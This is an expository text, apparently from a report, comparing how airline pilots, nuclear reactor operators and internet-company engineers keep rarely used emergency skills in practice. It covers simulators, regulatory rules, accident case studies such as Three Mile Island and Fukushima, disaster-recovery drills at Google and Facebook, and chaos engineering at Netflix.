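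A training module has three phases. The crew first flies a realistic flight while an instructor assesses broad abilities, such as hand flying, use of automation, decision-making and workload management. The crew then does short exercises in demanding manoeuvres. Finally, it flies varied scenarios while the instructor concentrates on the abilities that looked weak in the first phase. A pilot who handled an engine failure correctly but never checked the other instruments might pass a traditional check, whereas an instructor in this system should notice the weakness and give the pilot more practice.

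Operational data can show an airline which problems its crews meet and which mistakes they make, but the data contain few examples of the rarest failures and none of failures that have yet to happen. An airline also learns little about a skill such as beacon navigation from flights on which nobody uses it. Evidence-based training therefore relies on the broad abilities carrying over from practised situations to new ones. A good test would be to give crews trained under each system the same unfamiliar failure and compare their responses.

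### Does recent flying still matter?

Two simulator studies suggest that recurrent sessions alone do not maintain airline pilots' manual skill, because performance varied with recent flying practice. According to Gan and Gan, Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that pilots' manual handling was related to their recent flying experience. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a precision approach by hand from raw data. Gan and Gan report that recent practice predicted performance more strongly than total flight experience or time since flight school.

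Regulators require airline pilots to complete recurrent training and checks, so the pilots in both studies had almost certainly done so. Their scheduled sessions had therefore not removed the differences associated with recent practice. Simulators might still be able to maintain manual skill, because the sessions may have included very little hand flying.

Some evidence suggests that recurrent simulator sessions included little manual flying. *Manual flying skills under the influence of performance shaping factors* states that line-oriented training often neglects basic flying skills. According to Leonidov, recurrent checks tend to concentrate on managing the automation, and examiners assess manual flying only briefly as part of larger scenarios. Flying a whole trip as the airline normally flies it means using the autopilot for most of the session. The requirement to practise outside normal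 limits, which includes a hand-flown departure and arrival, took effect only in 2019, after both studies, so today's pilots may get more manual practice in the simulator than the pilots studied did.

Selection could also explain part of the link between recent practice and manual flying skill. Haslbeck and Hoermann chose participants at random, which helped make the sample representative, but they did not randomly assign pilots to fly more or less by hand. Pilots who enjoy hand flying may do it more often and also be better at it. Short-haul pilots land more often than long-haul pilots, but may also differ in age and fatigue. Recent practice predicted skill better than total experience did, which makes seniority alone a less likely explanation but does not rule out differences in talent or enthusiasm.

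Other studies leave the same question open. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, had 57 Airbus pilots fly a 45-minute approach and landing, and found that performance differed with their level of practice and training. Because practice and training varied together, the comparison cannot separate their effects. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for the US airline pilot's licence. Airline pilots can evidently stay qualified while their basic instrument flying is below that standard.

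An experiment could settle whether simulator practice can replace live practice by randomly assigning pilots to three groups. One group would keep the normal schedule, another would have extra raw-data sessions in the simulator, and the third would fly more approaches by hand on scheduled flights. If the simulator group performed as well as the group that practised on live flights, airlines could maintain manual flying skills without live practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommended either training aimed at manual skills or schedule changes, such as more frequent switches between long-haul and short-haul flying. They apparently thought that simulator practice might help if it targeted manual skills.

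### Hand flying on scheduled flights

In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and scheduled flights. Gan and Gan report that the agency cited a rise in manual handling errors and argued that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skill. Later that year, a joint government and industry working group recommended that pilots get opportunities to practise. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also issued a bulletin in 2013 recommending manual flying in recurrent training and, where practical, on ordinary flights. The FAA repeated its advice in 2017.

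Part of the concern is loss of control, in which an aircraft leaves its intended flight path because the crew no longer controls its attitude, speed or height. Leonidov counted 73 such accidents and incidents on commercial jets between 2010 and 2024. Reports on 41 of them cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. Each of these causes calls for different training, and Leonidov acknowledges he cannot isolate the effect of fading manual skill.

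Another reason to hand-fly on live flights is the amount of practice it gives. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study averaged 623 flying hours a year. Two four-hour simulator courses would give them eight hours at the controls, much of it spent on emergencies. Hand-flying for ten minutes on each of 50 flights would give them about the same number of hours, spread through the year, at almost no extra cost. They would also be practicing in the real aircraft and in real weather.

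Scheduled flights are a poor place to practise other skills. Pilots can hardly practise stalls or flying with blocked airspeed sensors when passengers are aboard. Casner and colleagues also doubted that steering by hand while following the flight director keeps pilots' instrument scanning sharp, because the display already shows them what to do. Pilots get more from hand flying if they switch off the flight director too, but this adds to the crew's workload, so the FAA encourages hand flying only when conditions make it safe.

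The advice lets airlines decide how much manual practice their pilots get. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, found that the agency had no way to ensure that pilots who had learned to manage the automation could still fly well by hand. Gan and Gan report that the Inspector General also considered the FAA poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Leonidov points out that the rules still do not require manual practice more often than the yearly check. The 90-day rule requires take-offs and landings but does not specify how much of the flight the pilot should fly by hand.

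Researchers do not yet know what interval between simulator sessions would be right. Leonidov proposes a schedule based on a model in which skill falls exponentially, with mental skills declining by about 30 percent in four months. At that rate, a pilot would drop below Leonidov's 80 percent threshold after about two and a half months. However, he attributes the 30 percent figure to Casner and colleagues, who tested each pilot only once, so their study did not measure decline over time. Flight recorders already log when the autopilot is on, so airlines could start by working out how many minutes each pilot had flown by hand and how well those minutes predicted performance at the next simulator check.

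## Simulators and required shifts in nuclear control rooms

Airline pilots can maintain some of their skill by switching off the autopilot on an ordinary flight, and nuclear operators can similarly practice routine tasks, such as raising a reactor's power by hand. But operators cannot burst a cooling pipe on a working reactor to test themselves, and severe accidents are so rare that most operators will never face one. The industry therefore rehearses accidents in simulators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires this practice and also requires operators to keep working real shifts.

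Even minor emergencies have become unusual. In a reactor trip, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. When the NRC changed its simulator rules in 2001, one public commenter said that some licensed operators had never seen a real trip. In its reply, published in the Federal Register, the NRC accepted that this might be true, because many plants were running for record periods without an unplanned shutdown.

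### Three Mile Island and the 1987 rule

On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened to relieve pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve's control mechanism had power.

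The other instruments were confusing too. Pressure was falling, as it does in a leak, but the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. Operators had learned never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically, and about half the core melted.

President Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It criticised the control room's design, the written procedures, the NRC and the operators' training, which had taught too little about the principles of reactor safety and had not prepared them for several failures at once. The operators had practised on a simulator owned by Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier. That simulator could not show the pressuriser level rising while pressure fell, which is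 what the operators saw during the accident. Engineers could have foreseen the problem, because a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the crew there had also cut back the cooling water at first.

In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set requirements for simulator training and testing. But until 1987, the NRC held that simulator experience was not necessarily equivalent to plant experience. The technology had known problems, and few simulators copied a specific plant.

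The NRC's 1987 rule required every operating test to include a plant walk-through and a session on an approved or certified simulator. Companies also had to test their simulators' performance periodically. According to an NRC guide, they had until 26 May 1991 to get a simulator ready for operating tests and for requalification, the industry's term for recurrent training. Every licensed power plant eventually acquired a plant-referenced simulator, a replica control room that models one particular plant.

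The same rule still required applicants to train on the real reactor, making five significant changes to its power or reactivity before they could get a licence. Reactivity describes whether the chain reaction is growing or dying away. In 2001 the NRC let applicants use simulators for these changes as well.

### The training and testing cycle

The current rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), usually called 10 CFR Part 55, which the NRC has amended many times. The table shows what a power reactor operator must do under the standard rules.

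| Requirement | How often |
|---|---|
| Work seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts | Every calendar quarter |
| Pass an operating test | Every year |
| Practise up to 12 operations and faults, including start-up, shutdown and losses of coolant, electrical power and feedwater | Every year |
| Practise up to 15 more, including stuck control rods, a broken steam line and a failed nuclear instrument | Every two years |
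| Complete a requalification programme and pass its written examination | At least every two years |
| Renew the licence | Every six years |

Each requalification programme lasts up to 24 months, and the next must follow promptly. The operating test samples abilities such as interpreting alarms, running the emergency cooling systems, deciding whether to activate the emergency plan and working as part of a control room team. The NRC has assessed crews as well as individuals since 1987, when it revised its requalification examinations to focus mainly on whether a crew could carry out safety-critical actions. If an operator fails, the NRC may require more training before the operator returns to licensed work.

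One of the listed faults, a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects reactivity, closely resembles the automation failures that pilots practise. Operators must deal with it every two years. They must also change the reactor's power by at least 10 percent under manual control every year.

Operators may do any of these exercises on a simulator instead of at the plant. Reactors run for many months between refuellings, so few operators start up a real one every year, and they have to do much of their routine practice on the simulator too. Senior operators, who direct the others, get credit for exercises in which they only give the instructions, so they can meet this requirement without touching the controls.

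Instead of following the standard list, a company may design its own programme, subject to NRC approval. It analyses its operators' jobs, sets learning objectives, builds the training around them, tests whether trainees have met them, and revises the course based on how people perform at work. Like evidence-based training in aviation, this method lets a company respond to weaknesses among its own crews.

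The simulator must be detailed enough to run every listed event that applies to the plant, and crews must be able to use the plant's own procedures on it. It must respond to the operators' actions as the plant would, in normal running and in accidents. Companies must test this throughout the simulator's life, correct any differences from the plant, keep the test results for four years and show inspectors any unfixed failures.

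These tests compare the simulator with "actual or predicted" plant performance. Engineers can use recordings from the plant for ordinary changes in power, but they have to rely on calculations for a severe accident that has never happened there. The regulation also limits the accidents a simulator must reproduce to those "to which the simulator has been designed to respond". An approved simulator could therefore be unable to reproduce an unforeseen combination of failures, which was the weakness of the Babcock & Wilcox simulator in 1979.

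### Why operators must also work real shifts

To keep their right to work, nuclear operators must work seven 8-hour shifts (56 hours) or five 12-hour shifts (60 hours) each quarter. For a shift to count, the operator must hold a crew position that requires a licence, carry out its duties and take responsibility for them. Observing a shift does not count, and neither does a simulator session. The airline rule is less strict in this respect, because it lets pilots make all three of their take-offs and landings in a simulator.

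An operator who misses the quarterly minimum must work at least 40 hours under a licensed operator's direction, in the position they will return to. Those hours must include a complete plant tour and all required handover procedures. A company representative must then certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

Judging by the tour and the handovers, real shifts keep operators familiar with the plant's current condition, which changes from day to day. One pump may be out of service for maintenance, an instrument may read slightly high, and an alarm may keep sounding for a reason everyone on the shift already knows. Operators learn these details by working there, and they practise passing them on to the next crew. They also deal with maintenance workers and staff elsewhere in the building, whom an instructor usually plays in a simulator session.

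A quiet shift does much less than simulator training to maintain emergency skills. An operator could meet the quarterly requirement by watching a reactor run at steady full power. The 747 pilots' trouble navigating without the flight computer suggests that watching an automatic system gives little practice in doing its work. In a simulator, the same operator could diagnose a coolant leak, make a mistake, see the consequences and try again within a few hours.

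The regulation specifies how many hours operators must work but not what they do in them, so it is hard to know whether 56 hours are enough. Companies already record each operator's shifts and annual test results, so they could check whether operators who work close to the minimum do worse in the simulator than colleagues who are on shift every week. However, operators who work few shifts may differ in other ways, such as spending most of their time in management or training jobs.

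### How far the 2001 rule let simulators replace the plant

The NRC used to require every new operator to make five changes to the power or reactivity of a real reactor. This was a small amount of practice, but it was expensive, disrupted the plant's output and meant letting a trainee adjust a working reactor. Since November 2001, companies have been able to let applicants make some or all of these changes on a plant-referenced simulator, so an applicant can get a licence without having made any of them on the real reactor.

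The NRC's conditions require the simulator to replicate the behaviour of the plant's most recent load of fuel, because a reactor responds differently after refuelling. Industry representatives asked the NRC to require only that the simulator "reasonably represent" the fuel. The NRC kept "replicate", by which it meant accuracy within the tolerances in the industry's own simulator standard. The applicant must also complete the exercise without departing from the plant's procedures or the planned scenario, and without errors in the simulator's performance.

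The five exercises that count come from a shorter list of controlled changes, such as starting up the reactor or dealing with a control rod in the wrong position. The list leaves out major accidents because the exercises are meant to give applicants experience of controlling the reactor. Applicants must still complete on-the-job training at the plant under a licensed operator's supervision.

Twelve of the 15 comment letters supported the change. One of these, from the Professional Reactor Operator Society, pointed out that trainees could still practise on the plant. Some critics argued that nobody should get a licence based only on operating a simulator. The NRC replied that on-the-job training prevented this, and that requiring the five changes on the real plant had "no measurable net benefit", given the expense and the risk. One critic asked for at least one real power change of 10 percent.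 The NRC thought the size of the change mattered less than whether the applicant understood the systems involved, and that trainees could make larger changes on a simulator anyway.

Others objected that simulators do not reproduce the stress of running a real reactor. The NRC said that routine, supervised changes cause little stress compared with a major emergency, real or simulated in an examination. Its examiners had watched operators and applicants for about 15 years and had seen no difference in their demeanour between simulators and real control rooms. This is fairly weak evidence, since people can look equally calm in both places and still make more mistakes in one, and the NRC did not cite a comparison of error rates. Its argument from risk is stronger, because a novice's error on a simulator cannot disturb a working plant.

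One commenter thought that operators who had never seen a real trip would make too many errors under stress when one happened. The NRC answered that rare trips made good simulators more important, and that most companies probably put new operators on crews with more experienced colleagues, although no regulation required them to. That safeguard will weaken if plants keep running well, because the operators who remember real trips will retire. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants whose operators had learned under manual control.

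The 2001 rule also ended the requirement that companies certify their simulators to the NRC and send it test results every four years. One commenter found it contradictory to rely more on simulators while checking them less. The NRC said the reports had been of minimal value and that companies still had to run the tests, which inspectors could review at the plant. If reviewers find a simulator unsuitable, the company may not use it for licence tests, requalification training or the five changes until it is fixed.

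The NRC plans to change these rules again by revising Part 55 in a broader rule on reactor licensing and oversight, according to the agency's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026). The NRC's *Documents for Comment* shows that the agency published the proposed rule on 24 September 2026, with draft revisions of its simulator guide and examination standards, and will take comments until 9 November. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. An earlier version of the simulator guide, announced in April in the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), would endorse the 2018 edition of the industry's simulator standard. The quarterly shifts and the five changes remain in force until a final rule takes effect.

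### How trained crews perform

Passing an annual test shows that a crew met a standard, but not much about how widely crews differ in a harder event. The best-known evidence on those differences comes from the International HRA Empirical Study, which the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway, ran with regulators and research institutes from several countries. Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely operators are to fail at a task, and the researchers wanted to compare these estimates with what real crews did.

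Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through scenarios in a research simulator at Halden. In the main scenario, a tube broke inside a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor heats a separate supply of water to make steam. A break lets radioactive water into the steam side, so the crew has to work out which steam generator is leaking and isolate it. In the easier version, the usual signs of a broken tube appeared, and crews took between about 10 and 21 minutes. Only one crew exceeded the researchers' 20-minute limit.

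In the harder version, a steam line broke at the same time, and crews lacked the radiation readings they normally use to identify a broken tube. All 14 licensed crews eventually isolated the right steam generator, but they took between about 20 and 45 minutes, and seven missed a limit of 25 minutes.

The crews were used to conventional panels but worked from computer screens at Halden, which may have slowed some more than others. The researchers set the time limits themselves, so missing one did not mean that the reactor would have been damaged. The study did not vary how the crews had trained, so it cannot show whether more simulator practice would have narrowed the gap. But it does show that a crew's result on a fault with clear symptoms is a poor guide to how it will do when those symptoms are missing. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study also had trouble with unfamiliar instrument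 failures, even when they reported practising with puzzling readings. An annual test made up of textbook faults could therefore miss the crews most likely to struggle.

### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

Unit 1 at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had an emergency cooling system, the isolation condenser, that its operators hardly ever used. The condenser takes steam from the reactor, cools it back into water in pipes that run through a tank, and returns the water to the reactor by gravity. It needs no pumps, but it works only when its valves are open.

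The condenser started automatically after the earthquake on 11 March 2011. Operators stopped it about ten minutes later because the reactor was cooling faster than their procedures allowed, and then switched part of it on and off by hand to control the temperature. The condenser was off when the tsunami flooded the plant's power supplies. The loss of control power also set off a safety circuit designed to detect a broken pipe, and the circuit signalled more valves to close.

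The operators had lost most of their lights and instruments and could not tell whether the condenser was working. When some valve indicators came back that evening, they opened two valves and saw steam, which soon stopped. They closed one of the valves again because they feared the tank had run dry. Meanwhile, managers in the plant's emergency centre believed the condenser was still cooling the reactor. The core was already overheating and later melted.

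The Japanese government's investigation committee, chaired by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, found that none of the operators on duty had ever run the condenser in service. It also found that staff at the plant and at the head office of TEPCO, the plant's owner, did not understand well enough how the condenser behaved when control power failed. In the committee's view, their mistaken belief that it was working delayed efforts to cool the reactor by other means.

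A separate commission set up by the Japanese parliament and chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa blamed organisations more than the people in the control room. It concluded that TEPCO could have responded more effectively if its staff had had better knowledge and training for severe accidents, better-inspected equipment and timely instructions.

Both inquiries support the claim that unfamiliarity made the response worse, but neither established that better-trained operators would have saved the core. Some of the condenser's valves were inside the reactor's containment and ran on power that the plant had lost. Even operators who understood the problem at once might have been unable to restart the cooling, though they would have known sooner that they needed another source of water.

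Two kinds of practice might have helped them realise this. A simulator could have taught them that the valves would close when control power failed, if TEPCO had prepared a scenario in which the plant lost all its power, including its batteries. Occasional runs of the real condenser would have been better for teaching them to recognise a working condenser by its steam, because the steam comes out of vents on the outside of the reactor building, which operators cannot see in a replica control room.

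## Disaster-recovery and failover drills

Large internet companies can rehearse disasters on their real equipment more freely than a nuclear plant can, because they run each service from several data centres. Engineers can cut one off and let the others take over its work. They call this failover, which means moving work from a failed system or site to a working one. A disaster-recovery test is a planned exercise in which an organisation restores service after a simulated or deliberately caused loss.

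Companies run disaster-recovery and failover drills mainly to find weak points in their systems, but staff also get practice in a kind of recovery they seldom perform. Some companies have now automated most of that recovery, so their drills can succeed without giving staff much practice.

### The steps of a drill

The organisers first choose a failure, such as a power cut at one data centre, and decide which services must survive it and how they will stop the drill if it goes wrong. They then take the site out of service, either by moving its work away in an orderly way or by cutting it off without warning. Staff or software restore the services elsewhere, and later bring the site back and return its work. The organisers record all faults, and the teams responsible fix them before the next drill.

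@Scale's *The Evolution of Disaster Recovery at Meta* (2023) describes a drill in which Meta shuts down a whole region, a group of neighbouring data centres. Meta developed the drill in 2022, when the electricity grid might have required one of its European sites to cut demand by half or more. Engineers redirect users to other regions, stop every program and power down every server. They then restart the region, let its data catch up and bring the users back.

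In the first version of this test, the software that starts and stops all the other programs responded to the shutdown signal itself, so it stopped too early and left other programs running with nothing to shut them down. Meta could hardly have found this fault by moving traffic away from a region that stayed switched on.

Bringing a site back can cause as much trouble as losing it. After one real network failure at Facebook, a storage system copied data at more than ten times its normal rate to catch up, which filled the network and delayed other services. A drill that ends once the backup site is working would miss this kind of fault.

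### Discussion exercises, sandbox tests and live drills

In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop exercise, staff talk through what they would do. *What is a cyber exercise*, from the Finnish university JAMK, repeats an official US definition in which participants discuss their roles and decisions without using equipment. In a sandbox test, engineers carry out the recovery on a separate copy of the system. In a live drill, they remove part of the system that customers are using.

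In a discussion, an engineer can find the instructions for restoring a database from a backup and explain them correctly. Restoring a copy in a sandbox might reveal that a command in the instructions is out of date, or that the database has outgrown the space set aside for it. A live drill would also reveal whether other services still work while the database is unavailable.

Krishnan (2012), in *Weathering the Unexpected*, recommends a sandbox for untried tests, but warns that its settings can differ from the live system's. Companies therefore often work up to the live drill. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes how engineers prepared to cut the power to a whole region without warning. They first tested regions not yet in service and "shadow" regions that replicate live ones, then small live regions, and finally large ones. Most of these drills tested storage and databases, and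 Meta is still working towards the same test on regions serving users.

EU rules, as reproduced in the consultancy Advisera's *Article 25*, require all but the smallest financial firms to include a switch to backup systems in their continuity tests, using "severe but plausible" scenarios.

### Google's disaster-recovery tests

Google's DiRT programme began in 2006 with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. It grew into a yearly event lasting several days. Krishnan, who ran it, writes that early tests had to be safe and non-disruptive, and that some were not very useful but got teams to take part. Later tests took offline the main servers that store Google's source code, and then a data centre.

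The drill's organisers bar key staff, experts and leaders from helping. If only one engineer knows how to restore a system, a drill that includes that engineer will go smoothly and hide the team's dependence on one person. Without the expert, colleagues have to follow the written instructions and practise the recovery themselves. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, expected new operators to have experienced colleagues beside them.

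In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View, California, by shutting down a data centre that ran many internal systems. Some teams moved their services onto their own workstations, but those failovers failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters, which an earthquake would have hit too. The outage also broke the authentication systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafés.

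Offices elsewhere had to take over urgent work around the clock, but to send them the alerts, staff had to change a setting in a system that the outage had affected. An internal approvals system moved successfully to another site, so a test of the computers alone would have passed. But the system was useless because everyone who could approve a request was in Mountain View, and only they could name substitutes.

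Google's emergency communications plan told staff to join a conference call. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and Google discovered that the line held only 40. The first exercise had not revealed this limit because too few people had joined. On another call, someone put the line on hold and everyone else had to listen to the music.

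Staff also had to keep a data centre running on generators through a long simulated power cut. They needed a large amount of diesel but couldn't reach the usual approvers and didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure. They solved the immediate problem only because one employee happened to offer to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

At Google, technical staff from different teams review each disaster-recovery test, and every test needs a plan for reversing it. A service may opt out if the organisers already know it will fail, since they would learn nothing new from an outage, but no service may skip a test by claiming that it would pass. A command centre monitors all the tests and steps in when one goes wrong.

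The tests have still caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. They also take hundreds of people several days. Krishnan considers them worthwhile despite this, but does not compare how teams performed in real failures before and after the drills. Her clearest evidence of learning comes from the call plan, where staff were repeating much the same exercise.

### Facebook's drain tests

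Facebook began its drills after Hurricane Sandy passed close to one of its main data centres in 2012. The company then had only three and could not have coped with losing one. In 2014, after smaller rehearsals, it switched off an entire data centre for a day. But drills on that scale take preparation, and the company's software changes constantly, so a recovery plan could go out of date long before the next drill.

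Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues (2018) describe Maelstrom, Facebook's disaster-recovery system. Maelstrom "drains" a data centre by sending its requests to other data centres. Each service has a runbook that lists its recovery tasks and specifies which must finish before others can start.

The order in which Maelstrom drains services matters because they depend on one another. It drains web traffic before the services that supply data to web pages, because otherwise the web servers would still receive users' requests but would have to fetch the data from far away. To drain a messaging service, it sends new conversations elsewhere, waits until few remain, and then cuts those off so that they reconnect to another site. One data centre's runbook for all user-facing traffic had 79 tasks and 109 such dependencies.

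Maelstrom checks that the service is healthy before and after each task. It moves traffic in steps so that the receiving data centres can adjust, and slows down if they show signs of strain. It runs independent tasks at the same time. In one real disaster, Maelstrom drained all user-facing traffic in 40 minutes and everything, including internal systems, in 110 minutes. Running the tasks one at a time would have taken more than six times as long.

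Facebook ran several drain tests a week, at different times of day, each on the data centre that had gone longest without one. Every quarter it also ran a harder "storm" test, which cut a data centre off from the network completely. The drain tests measured how long each task took, how much load the other sites and the network carried, and whether users noticed anything. They also exposed dependencies that nobody had recorded. In one test, engineers restored web traffic before a service it relied on, and errors continued for more than five hours until they restored that service.

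Veeraraghavan and colleagues report that Maelstrom helped Facebook handle more than 100 data-centre outages in over four years, but elsewhere in the paper they apply the same figure to data-centre failures and software incidents together. They also say that only a handful of incidents a year took out a whole data centre, which would make perhaps 20 in that time. Most of the 100 were therefore probably software failures, in which draining traffic gave engineers time to find the cause. In one, Facebook detected the fault in 2 minutes and drained the traffic in 7, while diagnosis took 20. These are Facebook's own figures, but they suggest that the same rehearsed response can help with faults engineers have not foreseen.

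### Automatic failover leaves operators less practice

The first drain tests covered only Facebook's web servers, yet they took more than ten hours, with many interruptions as engineers ran into unknown dependencies. By 2018, the company was testing its recovery far more often, but each test gave staff much less to do because Maelstrom ran it automatically and paged operators only when something unexpected happened.

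Some tests stall because a health check fails or a task takes too long, and an operator then has to step in. Veeraraghavan and colleagues say this happens once in several dozen tests. If Facebook ran three tests a week and one in 36 stalled, there would be one stall every 12 weeks across everyone who took turns on call. Other surprises also lead to pages, so operators would step in more often than this, but an individual might still go a long time without having to.

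Drain tests also leave out some of the hardest decisions. In a real disaster, operators may override a health check, or ignore a dependency that protects performance rather than correctness, to move users sooner. A drain test normally respects every dependency. Facebook runs controlled experiments that break the less important ones, but operators mostly weigh speed against safety during real emergencies.

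Facebook originally hoped to take people out of disaster recovery altogether, but gave up because engineers could not put operators' analysis and judgement into software without making it far too complicated. The company therefore depends on people for the part it could not automate, as Bainbridge predicted. Veeraraghavan and colleagues say that Maelstrom greatly reduces operators' workload and errors, but they do not report how well operators recover a service without it.

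Frequent automatic tests are still useful. Before Facebook began running them, its recovery tools had often "atrophied" because the systems around them had changed, and this delayed the response to real disasters. An outdated runbook would hinder even a skilled operator. The tests keep the runbook current, but the operator needs a different exercise to stay in practice. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, lists maintaining current skills among the common purposes of a drill. A company could do this by switching Maelstrom off for some drills and having staff drain a small service by hand.

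### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone at Facebook issued a command to check the capacity of its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the whole backbone instead (Facebook, 2021). A checking tool should have blocked it but had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell the rest of the internet where to find its sites, could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the announcements that made the servers themselves reachable. Communications of the ACM asked Facebook about the exact command and bug, but Facebook has not published them.

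*How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) reports that the Facebook outage lasted about six hours and also affected the company's internal tools. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where security procedures slowed them down.

Facebook had practised the last stage of the recovery. Electricity use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and turning everything on at once could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. Data Centre Review's *Facebook outage caused by routine maintenance error* (2021) quotes the company as saying that storm drills had given staff the "confidence and experience" to bring services back gradually. The restart went fairly smoothly, but we have only the company's word that the drills were the reason.

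Facebook had never run a drill in which it lost the backbone. Draining traffic works only if a healthy data centre can take it, and Veeraraghavan and colleagues had stated in 2018 that their method assumed a disaster would affect only part of the company's infrastructure. The outage hit every data centre at once, so draining, the response that staff and software had rehearsed most, was useless. More drain tests would not have revealed this weakness, because each left the other data centres connected.

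### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had an outage of more than 14 hours on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began with automation meant to keep a service available. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of a program were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. One copy had fallen behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses there. The program could not repair this, so engineers fixed it by hand. They identified the problem in 50 minutes and had restored the addresses after a little over two and a half hours.

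Many other AWS systems rely on DynamoDB. One tracks the physical servers on which customers start new virtual machines, and has to renew its "lease" on each server every few minutes. The leases expired during the outage. When the database came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so it made no progress.

AWS writes that this situation had "no established operational recovery procedure". Engineers cautiously tried several fixes. Almost two hours after the database recovered, they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues. Renewing all the leases took about 75 more minutes, and a backlog of network updates then delayed customers for several more hours.

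Two automatic failovers also went wrong. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as designed, but a system that holds account information sent it invalid responses, which blocked legitimate users. The designers had only planned for that system failing to respond. Later, faulty health checks caused the failover software to take working equipment out of service, and engineers switched automatic failover off to restore capacity. An operator who has only practised starting a failover may be slow to recognise when to stop one.

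AWS does not say which parts of the recovery staff had rehearsed. The support site's move worked as planned, which may reflect earlier testing or just sound design. There was no procedure for restoring the leases, so staff can hardly have drilled one, although they may have practised the general techniques of limiting work and restarting machines. AWS says it will add automated tests of that recovery. These should catch software faults, but staff would also need practice recovering a system that is stuck for another reason.

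### Meta's scheduler failure

*(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful recovery at Meta. A buggy update caused the scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run on which servers, to stop jobs that should have kept running. One of these was a data store that the scheduler itself needed, so the scheduler failed too. Engineers couldn't undo the update because they normally used the scheduler to do that.

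Meta releases updates in stages, so the bug reached only one data centre. Engineers moved its users to other sites, and most people had only a short outage. The team then used a recovery tool that can start programs without a scheduler. They launched a temporary copy of the scheduler with the faulty code turned off, let it restart the other jobs, and undid the update in the usual way.

The data store should never have depended on the scheduler it supported. Meta has automated tests to catch such circular dependencies, and it claimed to have solved the problem in *Lights Out, Systems On*, published three weeks before Lopreiato and colleagues' account. They do not date the incident, so it may have happened before the tests took their present form. Even so, the recovery depended on a tool that Meta had prepared in case prevention failed.

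Meta regularly drains users in drills, so that work was familiar, but starting a scheduler by hand was not. Although automated checks continuously test the recovery tools, Lopreiato and colleagues say that engineers "rarely interact" with them because major outages are so uncommon, and that this can make people less able to use them confidently and correctly under stress. Meta therefore introduced regular, mandatory drills in which teams use the tools to work through recovery scenarios. The company could measure the drills' effect by timing each engineer's first attempt in every session, before any coaching, and comparing those times with the number of weeks since the engineer last practised.

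## Deliberate faults and practice incidents in software operations

Meta's recovery drills are practice for a rare emergency. Software companies also cause much smaller failures on purpose, some of them every working day, by shutting down a single server or making one program respond slowly. Engineers call this fault injection or chaos engineering.

Companies deliberately introduce faults to find weak points in their software, to stop teams from depending on a service that never seems to fail, and to train people to diagnose faults. A fault that serves one of these purposes may do nothing for the others. If the software keeps running without help when a server fails, engineers learn that it can handle that failure, but they get no practice at repairing the software.

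### An experiment on live users

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes a method used at Netflix. Engineers first choose a measure of normal service, which at Netflix is the number of users who start a video each second. This number rises and falls predictably over the day. The engineers predict that a fault will not change it, then cause the fault for a small group of users and compare them with a control group, looking for evidence that the prediction was wrong.

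One Netflix service stores the point where each viewer stopped watching. If it fails, the video should start from the beginning, which is annoying but still lets people watch. Engineers can test this by making the service fail for some users and comparing them with a group for whom it still works. If both groups start videos at about the same rate, the engineers can be more confident in the system. If the affected group starts fewer, they have found a weakness before a real failure affects everyone.

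*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes the platform that Netflix built to run these experiments. In the paper's example, the platform randomly assigns 1 percent of users to each of two groups and sends each group's requests to a separate small copy of the service that engineers are watching. Each copy has two servers, while the main service has 180. Engineers can then compare the two sets of servers as well as the two sets of users.

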